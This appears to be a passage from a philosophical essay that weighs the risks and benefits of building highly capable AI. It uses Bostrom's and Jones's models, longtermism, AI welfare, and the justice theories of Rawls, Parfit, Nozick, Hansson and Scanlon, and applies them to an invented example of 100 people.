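Bostrom's advice to develop quickly and then pause comes from a more elaborate model, in which safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system. In the main scenarios, research first cuts risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then at 25 per cent a year for another year, and more slowly after that. The best pause is often 1.3 years, which is when the assumed fast period ends. If the initial risk is 50 per cent and the system is ready today, raising the rate of progress in the next period from 5 to 10 per cent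 a year lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 4.1 years. The advice to pause briefly therefore depends on a guess about how soon safety research will slow down.

Advances in ordinary medicine could also lengthen the best pause. In that same scenario with slower progress, it would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the death rate before launch fell to the level that superintelligence is assumed to achieve. Bostrom considers such a medical breakthrough more plausible if AGI is decades away. Giving extra weight to the worse off would instead favour an earlier launch. Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as by driving the work into secret or military programmes, and so declines to recommend any particular policy.

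### Economic growth against the risk of extinction

AI may bring wealth as well as longer lives, but wealth alone justifies much less risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) supposed that AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year and brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year society uses it. Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to see what the answer depends on.

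The resulting rule is to keep using AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. If growth is 10 per cent and the yearly risk is 1 per cent, the ratio is 10, so society should keep using AI until people are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten years of consumption. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead, the ratio is 5, and society shouldn't start because a year of life is already worth more than five years of consumption.

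How long it takes to get from six to ten depends on how fast extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with a number called gamma. If gamma is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, whether a person is poor or rich. Society should then use AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three risk of extinction. If gamma is 2, each doubling adds half as much well-being as the one before. Society should then stop after 4.5 years, when people are 57 per cent richer and the accumulated risk is 4 per cent. On Jones's figures for that case, even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better than the average American's is today, so it would not justify much risk.

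Jones also built a model in which all the risk comes at once, as it does in Bostrom's simplest case. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth taking for different benefits.

| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
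| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones considers the results for a gamma of 1 unappealing, since they imply that almost any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. At higher values of gamma, halving the death rate justifies far more risk than infinite wealth does. Extra consumption has diminishing returns, whereas longer lives and the risk of extinction are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units".

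Bostrom and Jones use different methods, but both arguments for accepting large risks depend on AI making people live much longer. Wealth matters more to people who have little of it, and Jones notes that the poor would be more willing than the rich to gamble for higher living standards. But Jones's model assumes that everyone consumes the same amount. A poor person who expects most of the growth to go to shareholders has much less reason to gamble.

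### Whose interests and which preferences count

Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper on timing leaves out future people. Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that the far future matters a great deal because so many people could live in it. Bostrom acknowledges the omission and defers the wider analysis to later work. Häggström replies that this gives Bostrom a ready excuse, because he can answer critics who call the conclusions reckless by saying that they merely follow from an assumption. Häggström also holds researchers responsible for which questions they publish on first, especially if a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before they publish the rest of the analysis.

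This complaint about emphasis is fair, but it doesn't reveal a mistake in the calculations. Philosophers often work out what a single moral view implies, and many people do care more about those now alive than about people who might live in a thousand years. But it is easy to repeat the comparison between superintelligence and surgery for a fatal illness without mentioning that it counts only people now alive, and readers who remember only the comparison will probably forget that restriction.

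The other objection, from Häggström, is that the models mostly count people's own well-being, although people also want things for others. Bostrom notes that grandparents might accept a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, but the young might want an earlier one to save their grandparents, so he expects these wishes roughly to cancel out. Even if they do, the calculation leaves out anyone's hope that humanity will continue after they die, because it covers only concern for people now alive.

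Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. A defender of the models could reply that people are confused about what they want, but Häggström considers it paternalistic to act on that view. The claim about the average person is a guess, and a survey might find that cancer patients answer differently from healthy students. Still, it exposes a real weakness in the models, because Bostrom's figures for risk aversion come from health economics research, and none of its subjects had experience of a life lasting centuries. Häggström also argues that developers need people's consent, which is a separate question from whether total benefit exceeds total harm.

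### Counting people who might live later

On an impersonal view, the total includes everyone who might ever live, whoever they turn out to be. The case for this view is that a happy life in the year 3000 seems as good as a happy life now. One objection is that somebody who never exists isn't deprived of anything, so extinction harms only the people it kills. But if that were all that mattered, a generation could use up the planet for its own pleasure and leave no children without doing anything wrong, and few people believe that.

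Counting future people changes the total enormously. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) considers an AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths. Bostrom once estimated, on conservative assumptions, that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. If those people are counted, the expected loss is ten billion lives.

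Counting future lives affects the case for delay just as much. At today's rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people die in ten years. Even if superintelligence could have saved them all, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if 10¹⁶ future lives were at stake and the delay lowered the risk of extinction by about six chances in a hundred million. Bostrom acknowledges that he showed in 2003 that, on an impersonal view, even very long delays can be best if they make extinction less likely.

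The impersonal view doesn't favour waiting forever, because something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, the best time to launch is when the gain from further safety work no longer exceeds the background risk of catastrophe. Suppose this background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, AI risk starts at 20 per cent, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year. The best time to launch would then be in about 29 years, when the AI risk is just under 1 per cent. Bostrom's basic model, which counts only people now alive, gives a wait of eight months for the same starting AI risk and rate of progress.

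Jones found that the effect of giving more weight to the future depends on whether AI reduces ordinary deaths. If AI brings infinite consumption but no such reduction, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk towards zero. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change can raise the acceptable risk above 90 per cent, because all later generations would live longer too. Even a longtermist calculation can therefore justify the gamble, on the assumption that only AI can provide those longer lives. If medicine could achieve the same a century later without AI, most of the reason for the gamble would disappear.

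Multiplying a tiny probability by a vast number of lives may also be a poor guide to action. Bostrom's larger estimates include people living throughout space or as computer simulations. Under some of these estimates, a risk of one in 10³⁰ would mean trillions of expected deaths, and Häggström points out that taking this literally would make it impractical to cross a street. He has some sympathy for longtermism but now considers it an impractical detour in arguments about AI, since people alive today are in danger too. That is sensible as long as the risk is substantial. If the risk were only one in a million, the decision would depend much more on how much future people count.

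### Counting the welfare of AI systems

The sum changes again if AI systems can feel pleasure and pain, though nobody knows whether they can. Total utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that adds up everyone's well-being, would then have to count their experiences as impartially as human ones. AI systems might one day far outnumber people and get much more pleasure from the same amount of energy, in which case giving them nearly all resources could produce the highest total.

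AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) presents utilitarian concern for happy AI systems as a danger to humanity. It compares such systems to the "utility monster", an imaginary creature that turns resources into pleasure so efficiently that a utilitarian ought to give it everything. It cites a paper in which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom describe a compromise that leaves humans 0.01 per cent of all resources and gives the rest to digital minds. The essay concedes that few utilitarians at AI companies may want humans to die out, but argues that some might accept a risk of extinction for the chance of a universe full of happy AI systems. If the public voted to keep humans in charge of AI, for example, such an employee might see the vote as an obstacle to a better future and try to get round it.

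The philosophical part of this argument is stronger than the evidence about AI companies. AI Frontiers points to friendships and marriages that link senior staff with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. But people in that movement disagree about utilitarianism. The essay also cites Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. This is one person's estimate, and it doesn't show what those professionals would do.

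A utilitarian can reply that an unwelcome conclusion doesn't refute impartiality. Slave owners would have disliked being told that their slaves' suffering counted as much as their own. AI Frontiers recommends an alternative called Eigenism, proposed by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. It weights concern for others by how closely one is connected to them, so parents may care more about their own children than about strangers. But Eigenism has problems too. The blog post *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* raises the question of whether it makes each of us matter 360 billion times more than foreign strangers. If concern should follow similarity, it is also hard to see why people shouldn't favour their own race or sex.

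Counting AI welfare also weakens the impersonal case for delay. Unlike an asteroid, an AI that killed everyone might go on to build its own civilisation. If its members led good lives, most of the future's value would survive. Anyone who wants to delay AI for the sake of the future must therefore believe that AI systems would feel nothing or live badly, or that human survival matters for its own sake. Uncertainty about AI welfare still favours some caution, because people can build AI later, once they understand its inner life better, but they can't reverse extinction. Even if AI successors were very happy, the deaths of eight billion people would still be an enormous harm in the total.

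### A limit on acceptable risk

In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a simpler approach, in which each person names the highest probability of extinction they would accept in exchange for the benefits of AI. He called this number the "Faust parameter", after the scholar who sold his soul to the devil, and put his own at 2 per cent. Häggström explains that Aaronson would accept this risk because many other things threaten humanity and AI might save us from them. Häggström doesn't give a number for his own parameter, but says it would be far below the present risk, which he judges to be at least 10 per cent.

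A Faust parameter is chosen by judgement rather than calculation, but it implies a view about how much AI could achieve. Aaronson's 2 per cent is close to the limit that Jones found for economic growth alone with a gamma of 3. Someone who chose a similar number but expected AI to double the human lifespan would have to explain why the number was so low, perhaps by pointing to future generations.

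Häggström warns against applying the 2 per cent limit separately to each new model. If a 2 per cent risk of extinction is acceptable for one release, the same reasoning would permit it for every later release, including those by competitors. After 35 releases that each met the limit, with an independent 2 per cent risk each time, humanity's chance of having survived would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49 per cent.

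In practice, the risks from successive models wouldn't be fully independent. If one model turns out to be harmless, a slightly improved version is probably harmless too, so the total risk would grow more slowly. But later models will be more capable, and surviving the weak ones is little evidence that the strong ones are safe. The remedy in either case is to set one limit on the total risk from all releases. To keep the total risk from 35 independent releases at 2 per cent, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06 per cent. No single company can enforce such a limit, because its competitors' releases count towards the same total.

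### The total for the 100 people

In the invented example, 100 people decide about a project with a 15 per cent chance of killing them all. If nobody builds the system, their scores add up to 10 × 80 + 60 × 50 + 30 × 20 = 4,400. If the project succeeds, they add up to 10 × 200 + 60 × 60 + 30 × 15 = 6,050. If it fails, the total is zero, so the expected total from building is 0.85 × 6,050 = 5,142.5. This is 742.5 more than the total from not building, and building would have the higher expected total until the risk reached about 27 per cent.

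Counting future people can reverse this result. Suppose 1,000 more people will live later, each with a score of 50, unless the system is built and the project fails. The total is then 54,400 without the system and 47,642.5 with it. The break-even risk falls from 27 per cent to about 3 per cent, although nothing has changed for the original 100 people.

For those 100 people, the total also conceals who gains.

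| Group | Number of people | Score if nobody builds | Expected score if they build | Change for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners and staff | 10 | 80 | 170 | +900 |
| The middle | 60 | 50 | 51 | +60 |
| The worst-off | 30 | 20 | 12.75 | −217.5 |

The whole surplus comes from ten people. The other 90 lose a total of 157.5, and the worst-off would lose even if the project were certain to succeed.

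Sharing money more evenly often raises total welfare, because a thousand pounds usually does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. The scores in the example measure how well people's lives go, so they already include this effect. A different project could have the same 15 per cent risk, but give the owners and staff 95 each, the middle 60 and the worst-off 50 if it succeeds. The scores would again add up to 6,050 on success, and the expected total would again be 5,142.5. Judged by expected total, the two projects are equally good, although success makes the 30 worst-off people poorer in the first and more than doubles their scores in the second.

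## Judging the shares by principles of justice

If two projects have the same expected total, preferring one because it does more for the worst-off requires a principle about how benefits should be shared. Philosophers have defended several such principles, and a project to build highly capable AI can satisfy some and violate others.

### The worst-off group

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, asks what rules people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows their class, their talents or what they want from life, and so nobody can rig the rules in their own favour. Rawls argues that they would refuse to maximise total welfare, because any of them might be among the people whose prospects were sacrificed for it. They would choose equal basic liberties for everyone. They would also choose the difference principle, which allows inequalities in income,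 wealth and authority only if they work to the greatest benefit of the worst off. Rawls accepts that leaving some people poorer so that others can flourish may be expedient, but denies that it is just.

Rawls illustrates the difference principle with entrepreneurs and unskilled labourers. Entrepreneurs may have better prospects only if lowering those prospects would make the labourers even worse off, for example because high rewards speed up innovation. By the same test, AI companies' profits are excessive and the arrangement is unjust if lower profits would leave the poorest people better off, even if the companies do everyone a little good. Rawls also ranks the basic liberties above the difference principle, so no gain in income can make up for the loss of a liberty such as the vote.

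Rawls expected that whatever helps the poorest will often help people in the middle too, a pattern he calls "chain connection". AI might break this pattern. A free medical chatbot could greatly help a villager who has no doctor, while the same technology ends the careers of accountants and translators. The difference principle would still favour such a project, since Rawls gives the better off no veto over benefits to the least advantaged. It is therefore a mistake to quote Rawls on behalf of everyone who loses from AI, because an accountant's loss counts directly only if it puts the accountant in the worst-off group.

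The difference principle was never well suited to judging a gamble in which everyone might die. Its full wording refers to the "greatest expected benefit of the least advantaged", so a large enough gain for the poorest could outweigh a considerable risk. People often confuse it with the maximin rule, which says to choose, under great uncertainty, the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If extinction were possible only with AI, maximin would forbid building it, however small the risk. Rawls distinguishes the two and denies that the case for the difference principle assumes extreme aversion to risk.

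A less demanding principle guarantees everyone a minimum and allows inequality above it. Its supporters can accept Rawls's liberties and equal opportunities, and then maximise welfare once everyone has the minimum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*, Rawls later acknowledged that maximin reasoning alone can't justify the difference principle against such "mixed conceptions". Maximin makes sense only when the rejected options could have intolerable outcomes, and a decent minimum prevents those. It is hard to decide how high the minimum should be, because a project that passes with a low minimum may fail with a slightly higher one. A minimum income also doesn't help people whom the project kills.

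### Priority and equality

Under the difference principle, the smallest loss to the worst off outweighs any gain to everybody else. The priority view, as Parfit defines it in *Equality or Priority?*, holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are, but enough benefits to the rich could still outweigh a loss to the poor. Parfit admits that the view doesn't specify how much extra weight the poor should get, so two people who hold it could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether to build it.

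Priority is easy to mistake for equality. A prioritarian cares how badly off people are, regardless of how far they are behind others. Parfit compares the worse off to people at high altitude, who find it harder to breathe, but not because other people are lower down. An egalitarian in Parfit's strict sense believes that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Suppose AI makes a thousand investors immensely rich and leaves everybody else as they were. A prioritarian would see a benefit of little weight, while an egalitarian would also see the added inequality as bad in itself. Both may fear the influence that so much money can buy, but that is an objection to an effect of the inequality rather than to the inequality itself.

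Valuing equality for its own sake is open to what Parfit calls the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, a disaster that reduces the rich to the level of the poor must be good in one way, although it helps nobody. Extinction looks like the extreme case, since it leaves everyone with nothing. Egalitarians can answer that equality is only one value among several, so extinction is still terrible overall. But this concedes that extinction is good in one way, which critics find absurd. Egalitarians could say instead that equality matters only among people who are alive, but a disaster that left survivors equally destitute would still count as good in one way.

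A safer position is that inequality is unjust only when it results from wrongdoing. Parfit calls this "deontic" egalitarianism and points out that it avoids the levelling-down objection. On this view, the unequal distribution of natural talent may not be unjust, because nobody decided on it. The view can still apply to AI, because the unequal results come from decisions by companies and governments.

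### Entitlement

On Robert Nozick's entitlement view, whether a distribution is just depends on how it came about. If people acquired their property justly and exchanged it freely, the result is just however unequal it is, and nobody has to repair it. AI shareholders may therefore gain far more than anyone else, provided that their companies paid for the chips and staff and had a right to use the training data. Some companies may not meet the last condition, as the case of the voice actor who agreed only to audiobooks suggests.

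*Anarchy, State and Utopia* (Nozick 1974) also draws a limit on ownership from John Locke. It argues that people may not take permanent ownership of an unowned thing if this leaves others who can no longer use it worse off, unless they compensate them. Someone who owns the only water hole in a desert can't charge whatever they like, even if all the other holes dried up by chance. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may sell it only on their own terms, because the sick have lost nothing they would otherwise have had.

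AI companies resemble the researcher as long as others can still get the same inputs. A company that bought nearly all the advanced chips would be closer to the owner of the water hole, because Nozick also forbids buying the whole supply of something if seizing it all would be unjust. This limit does little for workers, because Nozick explicitly excludes the harm that sellers suffer when a competitor enters their market. A translator who loses her clients to a chatbot therefore has no claim under this limit.

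Nozick's remarks on patents are less favorable to the companies. He suggests that a patent should last roughly as long as someone else would have needed to make the invention independently. When rivals are only months behind, this reasoning supports a privileged position for months, but not permanent control of the technology.

Egalitarians will question the starting point. Parfit imagines manna falling from the sky, more of it on some people than on others, and doubts that the lucky ones own it just because it fell on them. The same doubt applies to people who farm better soil or were born with more talent. Since AI models learn from what millions of other people wrote, their makers have also received a kind of manna, though they did a lot of work with it. But Parfit warns that this only "clears the decks". Even if the owners have no special claim to their advantage, we need a further argument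 to show that everyone else should have an equal share.

### Whether Rawlsian justice reaches the decision to build

Rawls wrote the difference principle for the "basic structure" of society, meaning its main political and economic institutions, not for every choice a person or company makes. Gabriel (2022) argues in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* that AI is now part of this structure. Courts, welfare offices and banks consist of people and technology working together, and algorithms increasingly influence who gets bail, public housing or a loan.

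Gabriel, a research scientist at DeepMind, argues that principles of justice apply to such systems for two reasons. The systems profoundly affect people's chances in life, and they affect "background justice", the conditions that stop many separate free transactions from adding up to a society in which the poor must accept whatever the rich offer. For example, if a credit-scoring system marks someone as a bad risk, the lender charges them more, which itself makes default more likely.

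On Gabriel's account, whoever deploys AI in these roles must be able to justify it publicly, and the systems must respect basic liberties and support fair equality of opportunity. A system that makes the most disadvantaged people worse off in absolute terms fails, whatever its other benefits. Even a system that improves their position may fail if another design would help them more. Gabriel also rejects the idea that companies can innovate as they please while governments redistribute the money afterwards, partly because a payment may not restore someone's self-respect. Persson and Hedlund (2021), in *The future of AI in our hands?*, likewise favour acting early. They predict that involving more groups in decisions about AI would spread its risks and benefits more evenly, but they don't test this.

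Most of Gabriel's argument concerns how institutions use AI. The essay mentions design and development, but its examples are systems already in use, and it compares them with "alternative system designs" rather than with having no system at all. This is a serious gap for highly capable AI, because rules for fair deployment would come too late if a company trained a model that killed everyone before any court or bank had adopted it.

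The argument can be extended to cover part of the gap. Rawls counts competitive markets and private ownership of the means of production among the major institutions. The laws that allow a company to build highly capable AI, subsidise its data centres and let it keep the profits surely belong with them. A legislature therefore has to ask whether those laws benefit the worst off, and it must include forbidding the system among the options it compares.

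Rawlsian justice applies directly to the laws on building AI, but only indirectly to a law-abiding company's decision to train a model. Gabriel holds that everyone has a duty to support just institutions, and that for people who create technology this plausibly becomes a duty not to subvert those institutions through what they deploy. Someone arguing that they also have a duty not to build a system would have to show that others would foreseeably use it unjustly, or that no institution could control it once it existed.

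### Priority to the old, the sick and the poor

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours building superintelligence sooner, although people who appeal to the worst off usually want AI development to slow down. People who are poor, ill or miserable have less to lose if the launch of superintelligence kills everyone and more to gain if it succeeds. People who are old or dying also can't wait ten years for a safer launch.

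Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. Bostrom cites this gap in reply to the objection that poor countries can more easily wait for AI because their populations are younger. The gap is considerably smaller when measured by how many years the average living person has left, but poor people can still expect to die sooner, which strengthens the case for developing AI quickly.

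The case also depends on how the length of a life affects who counts as badly off. Bostrom considers four ways of counting.

| What makes someone better off | Who gets priority | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| More years still to live | The old and the dying | Earlier |
| More years already lived | The young | Pulls towards later |
| A longer life in total | People whose whole lives will be short | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
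| Reaching about 70, with little value in later years (the "full cup") | People who may not reach 70 | Considerably later |

Bostrom rejects counting the years already lived. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they receive a therapy that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. It seems implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just because they have lived less. Counting the total length of life gives the two equal claims. In rich countries, people around 80 have the shortest expected total lives, because the young will benefit from decades of medical progress and centenarians have already outlived nearly everyone. In poor countries, high infant mortality makes the pattern less clear.

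The "full cup" view reverses Bostrom's conclusion. If a life is more or less complete at 70, the centuries that AI might add are worth little, so the old have little at stake, while the young could lose decades that matter. Bostrom answers that people who hold this view confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now accompany it. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would trade at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that people past 70 value staying alive, but weak evidence that a person's fifth century would matter as much as a teenager's chance of reaching 40. Someone who gives the later years less weight, rather than none, can still keep part of the case for delay.

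Bostrom's argument also groups together people whose claims may differ. Parfit distinguishes people who are worse off now from people who are worse off over their whole lives. An 85-year-old millionaire with cancer is badly off now, but may have had a far better life than a healthy 30-year-old farmer in a poor country will ever have. Giving priority to those who are worse off now favours the millionaire, who needs AI soon, while giving it to those with worse lives overall favours the farmer, who has more time to wait for a safer launch.

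The claim that the poor have more to gain also assumes that the benefits will reach them, and Bostrom's paper does not cover distribution between countries. This assumption matters less when the benefit is larger. Suppose a woman of 60 in a poor country can expect to live 15 more years, and a launch has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone immediately. If no treatment ever reaches her, the launch reduces her remaining life expectancy to 13.5 years. If success would give her some chance of living another 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's model, her life expectancy rises as long as that chance exceeds about 0.12 per cent. If the treatment would add only 20 years, the chance has to exceed about 8 per cent.

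Poor access is therefore a weak objection for anyone who accepts Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years and simply adds up expected years, but a much stronger one for anyone who expects ordinary medical progress at prices most of the world can't afford. People with no prospect of access can only lose from the gamble, even if they have little to lose.

### Citizens, everyone alive and future people

Who counts as the worst off depends on whose shares one compares. Rawls describes a society as a more or less self-sufficient association for mutual advantage, and his principles of justice govern how to divide what its members produce together. Suppose a country builds highly capable AI, taxes the profits and raises the incomes of its poorest citizens from £12,000 to £15,000. The AI also replaces call centres abroad, where the incomes of the poorest people fall from £900 to £700. The project improves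 the position of the worst off in the country that builds it but worsens the position of the worst off in the world. The reverse could happen if AI put low-paid clerks in a rich country out of work but brought cheap diagnosis to villages that have no doctor.

As Parfit notes, the greatest inequalities are global, so someone who opposes inequality only within their own country may support less redistribution worldwide than a utilitarian would. The priority view has no natural national limit, because under it what matters is how badly off people are in absolute terms, whatever their nationality. Defenders of the narrower scope can reply that governments owe special duties to their own citizens, who pay the taxes and obey the laws. This reply is reasonable for profits but much weaker for catastrophic risk, because an AI system launched in one country may kill people in every country.

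Parfit imagines a "Divided World" whose two halves don't know of each other, and many people would see no injustice in one half being richer. Countries exposed to the same AI launch are in a very different position. Even someone who cares only about the inequalities they produce themselves would have to count the foreigners their project harms.

Applying the principles to future people raises other difficulties. Rawls's final statement of the principles, reproduced in Pomona College's *Rawls’s Principles of Justice* (2015), makes the difference principle subject to a "just savings principle". Seven Pillars Institute's *Just Savings Principle* explains that the main duty to later generations is to save enough material capital to maintain just institutions. Building an AI that let a small group permanently abolish those institutions would plainly conflict with the duty's purpose. The duty gives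 much less support to taking risks now to make our descendants very rich, because just institutions don't require great wealth. It is also hard to apply to extinction, because it assumes that there will be successors to save for.

A prioritarian can count future people directly, but gives less weight to benefits to them if they will be richer than people today. In *Should welfare equality be a global priority?*, Stefánsson discusses an investment by one generation that increases inequality between generations. Stefánsson thinks most people would still call it an improvement, at least if the first generation is sufficiently well-off, and points out that this judgement constrains what else a prioritarian can believe. AI is a harder case because some of the people it would harm are already poor.

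### The 100 people again

A simple way to give priority to the worse off is to add up the square roots of people's scores instead of the scores. Raising one person from 16 to 25 then counts as much as raising another from 81 to 100, because each change adds 1 to the sum. A prioritarian could also choose a stronger or weaker weighting than the square root.

The table applies it to both projects at the same 15 per cent risk. If they succeed, the first leaves the worst-off with 15 each and the second leaves them with 50.

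| Measure | Nobody builds | First project | Second project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 4,400 | 5,142.5 | 5,142.5 |
| Expected total of square roots | 648 | 614 | 658 |
| Expected score of each worst-off person | 20 | 12.75 | 42.5 |

With square-root weighting, the first project is worse than not building. It would break even at a risk of about 10 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for the unweighted total. The second project is still worth building, and would remain so up to a risk of about 16 per cent.

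The difference principle rules out the first project at any level of risk, because the worst-off fall from 20 to 15 even if it succeeds. A guaranteed minimum of 12 would permit that outcome, but a minimum of 18 would rule it out, and a minimum of 25 would also rule out the present arrangement. To judge the shares, Nozick would need to know how the owners came to have 200 points each, which scores alone can't show.

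If we apply the difference principle to expected scores, the second project beats the baseline at any risk below 60 per cent. This result is alarming for a principle with a reputation for caution. It arises because, as Bostrom argues, people who are badly off have less to lose. Rawls could fairly object that the principle is meant for distributing income, wealth and authority, and that nobody should use it to decide what risk of killing people is acceptable.

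The priority view has a similar problem, because the verdict depends on when one applies the weights. The figure of 614 comes from weighting people's scores in each possible outcome and then averaging, which is an *ex post* judgement. If one instead weights each person's expected score, which is an *ex ante* judgement, the first project scores 666 and beats the 648 for not building, though the facts and square roots are the same. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the ten owners and staff, and the 30 worst-off people have poorer prospects than before on either method.

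## Testing whether anyone may impose the risk without consent

The sums for the 100 people simply weigh a 15 per cent chance of death against the benefits. The result is the same whoever creates the danger, and whether or not anyone agreed to it. Deontologists object to this. If a company may not kill people to cure other people's diseases, it seems wrong for it to gamble with their lives for the same purpose. Philosophers call such a gamble a risk imposition, because it exposes people to a chance of harm they did not choose.

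### A right not to be exposed to risk

The deontological argument begins with the right not to be killed or injured, which few people dispute. Its proponents infer that people also have a right not to be put in danger. This step needs some defence, because most risks never turn into harm. Suppose the air in a factory makes a quarter of the workers seriously ill, while the rest are not susceptible to it. It is not obvious what the factory has done to the workers who stay healthy.

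*Risk and Rights* (Steigleder, 2012) takes a case like this from the legal philosopher Stephen Perry. Perry concludes that the risk itself did not harm the healthy workers, because it only reflected our ignorance about who was vulnerable. It could still infringe their rights, though, because those rights also protect an interest in staying safe. Most people would say the same of a man who plays Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger and finds the chamber empty.

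The right not to be put at risk without consent can't be absolute, because it would then forbid driving. It could be limited to risks above a fixed probability, but the philosopher Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, agrees with Nozick that theories of rights can't determine what that probability should be. Under these theories, stealing a penny is wrong, as is stealing a fortune, so there is no principled way to permit small violations.

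In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker uses this difficulty against the critics of AI. People who drive to work risk running somebody over, and people who chat to a neighbour risk passing on the flu. Decker thinks that deontologists who do these things can hardly oppose AI without hypocrisy, and that they have become consequentialists once they start arguing about how much risk is too much.

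Steigleder describes a difference between driving and building highly capable AI other than the probability of harm. Without it, the charge of hypocrisy would succeed. Some risks come with actions so ordinary that banning them would severely restrict everyone's freedom, so people may impose these risks within limits. Other risks would do too much damage to people's well-being if everyone were allowed to impose them, so anyone who does needs a sufficient reason. Driving to work and talking to neighbours plausibly belong in the first group, but training the most powerful AI models does not, since people can lead full lives without ever doing it. On this view, the purpose of the act and who bears the danger matter as well as the probability of harm. Hansson points out that it makes a moral difference whether someone risks their own life or somebody else's to earn themselves a fortune.

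### Hansson's criterion

Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk and looks for the conditions that override it by revising simpler rules. A rule that permits any risk whose total benefit outweighs it would let a polluting factory endanger its neighbours as long as the rest of the country made enough money from it. Permitting a risk only if it benefits the person exposed would protect the neighbours, but it would also ban traffic, because strangers' driving puts me at risk without benefiting me.

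Reciprocity helps, since I can accept other people's driving in return for being free to drive. But most exchanges are less direct. I may live near a factory that makes something you use, while you live near one that makes something I use. Hansson therefore applies the test to the whole social system of risk-taking, which has to leave each exposed person better off. That test alone would still allow a protected upper class to leave all the dangerous work to a lower class only slightly better off than it would be outside society. So Hansson also requires fairness, and the final rule permits exposing a person to a risk only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that leaves that person better off.

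Traffic clearly belongs to such a system. Drivers pass tests, carry insurance and obey the same rules, and nearly everyone depends on goods that arrive by road. It is harder to find a system that covers highly capable AI. A farmer in a country with no AI industry can't expose an AI company's staff to a comparable danger, and no agreement guarantees the farmer anything in return for bearing the risk from AI. A defender of the company could answer that the relevant system is modern technology as a whole, from which almost everybody gains. But then any new project would pass the test, however dangerous, because vaccines and tractors have already done so much good. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, the philosopher Emma Curran notices a similar loophole when people justify risky measures in bundles. She notes that a measure that contributes nothing can "piggyback" on a programme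 that is worthwhile without it. To close the loophole, one should compare the system with the AI project to the same system without it.

Whether that comparison favours the project depends on the person. A dying patient who would get the new treatments has much to gain, while a healthy farmer who would never get them can only lose. If success brought 1,400 more years of life, as in Bostrom's model, even a small chance of treatment would make the gamble advantageous in expected years for almost anyone. So Hansson's criterion doesn't forbid risking everybody's life when the benefit is large enough and shared widely enough. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has to deny that a person's advantage equals their expected gain, which Hansson allows.

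The fairness requirement is also incomplete. Hansson calls the rule preliminary and doesn't define a fair share, which a Rawlsian and a prioritarian would define differently. The present arrangement would still have trouble meeting either definition, because shareholders have a claim to the profits while people who own no shares bear the risk of extinction.

The criterion changes what a developer has to prove. In ordinary risk analysis, a developer only has to show that the total benefits exceed the total risks. Hansson asks for reasons why a particular person, "Ms. Smith", should be exposed. Klotz also puts the burden of proof on the builders, but doesn't say to whom they owe the proof. A company can't write to eight billion people separately, but it could at least explain what its project offers a pensioner in Japan or a farm labourer in Malawi. If the project offers the labourer nothing,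 a large total benefit doesn't satisfy the criterion.

### Complaints that one person can make

Contractualism supports a similar concern for individuals for different reasons. It holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no affected person could reasonably reject. T. M. Scanlon, who developed this theory, allows people to object to what a principle would do to them, but not to add their objections together.

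*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) repeats Scanlon's example of Jones, who is suffering painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. The only way to save him is to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. However many millions are watching, no viewer has a complaint as strong as Jones's, so the broadcast must be interrupted.

When the harm is uncertain, *ex ante* contractualists discount each person's complaint by how unlikely that person is to suffer the harm. Suppose one project gives each of 100 people a 15 per cent chance of dying, and another gives each of 100 million people a chance of 15 in 100 million. A rule that minimises expected deaths would treat the projects alike, because each has 15. An *ex ante* contractualist would treat them differently, because everyone exposed to the first has a grave complaint, while nobody exposed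 to the second has a stronger complaint than they would have about an everyday danger.

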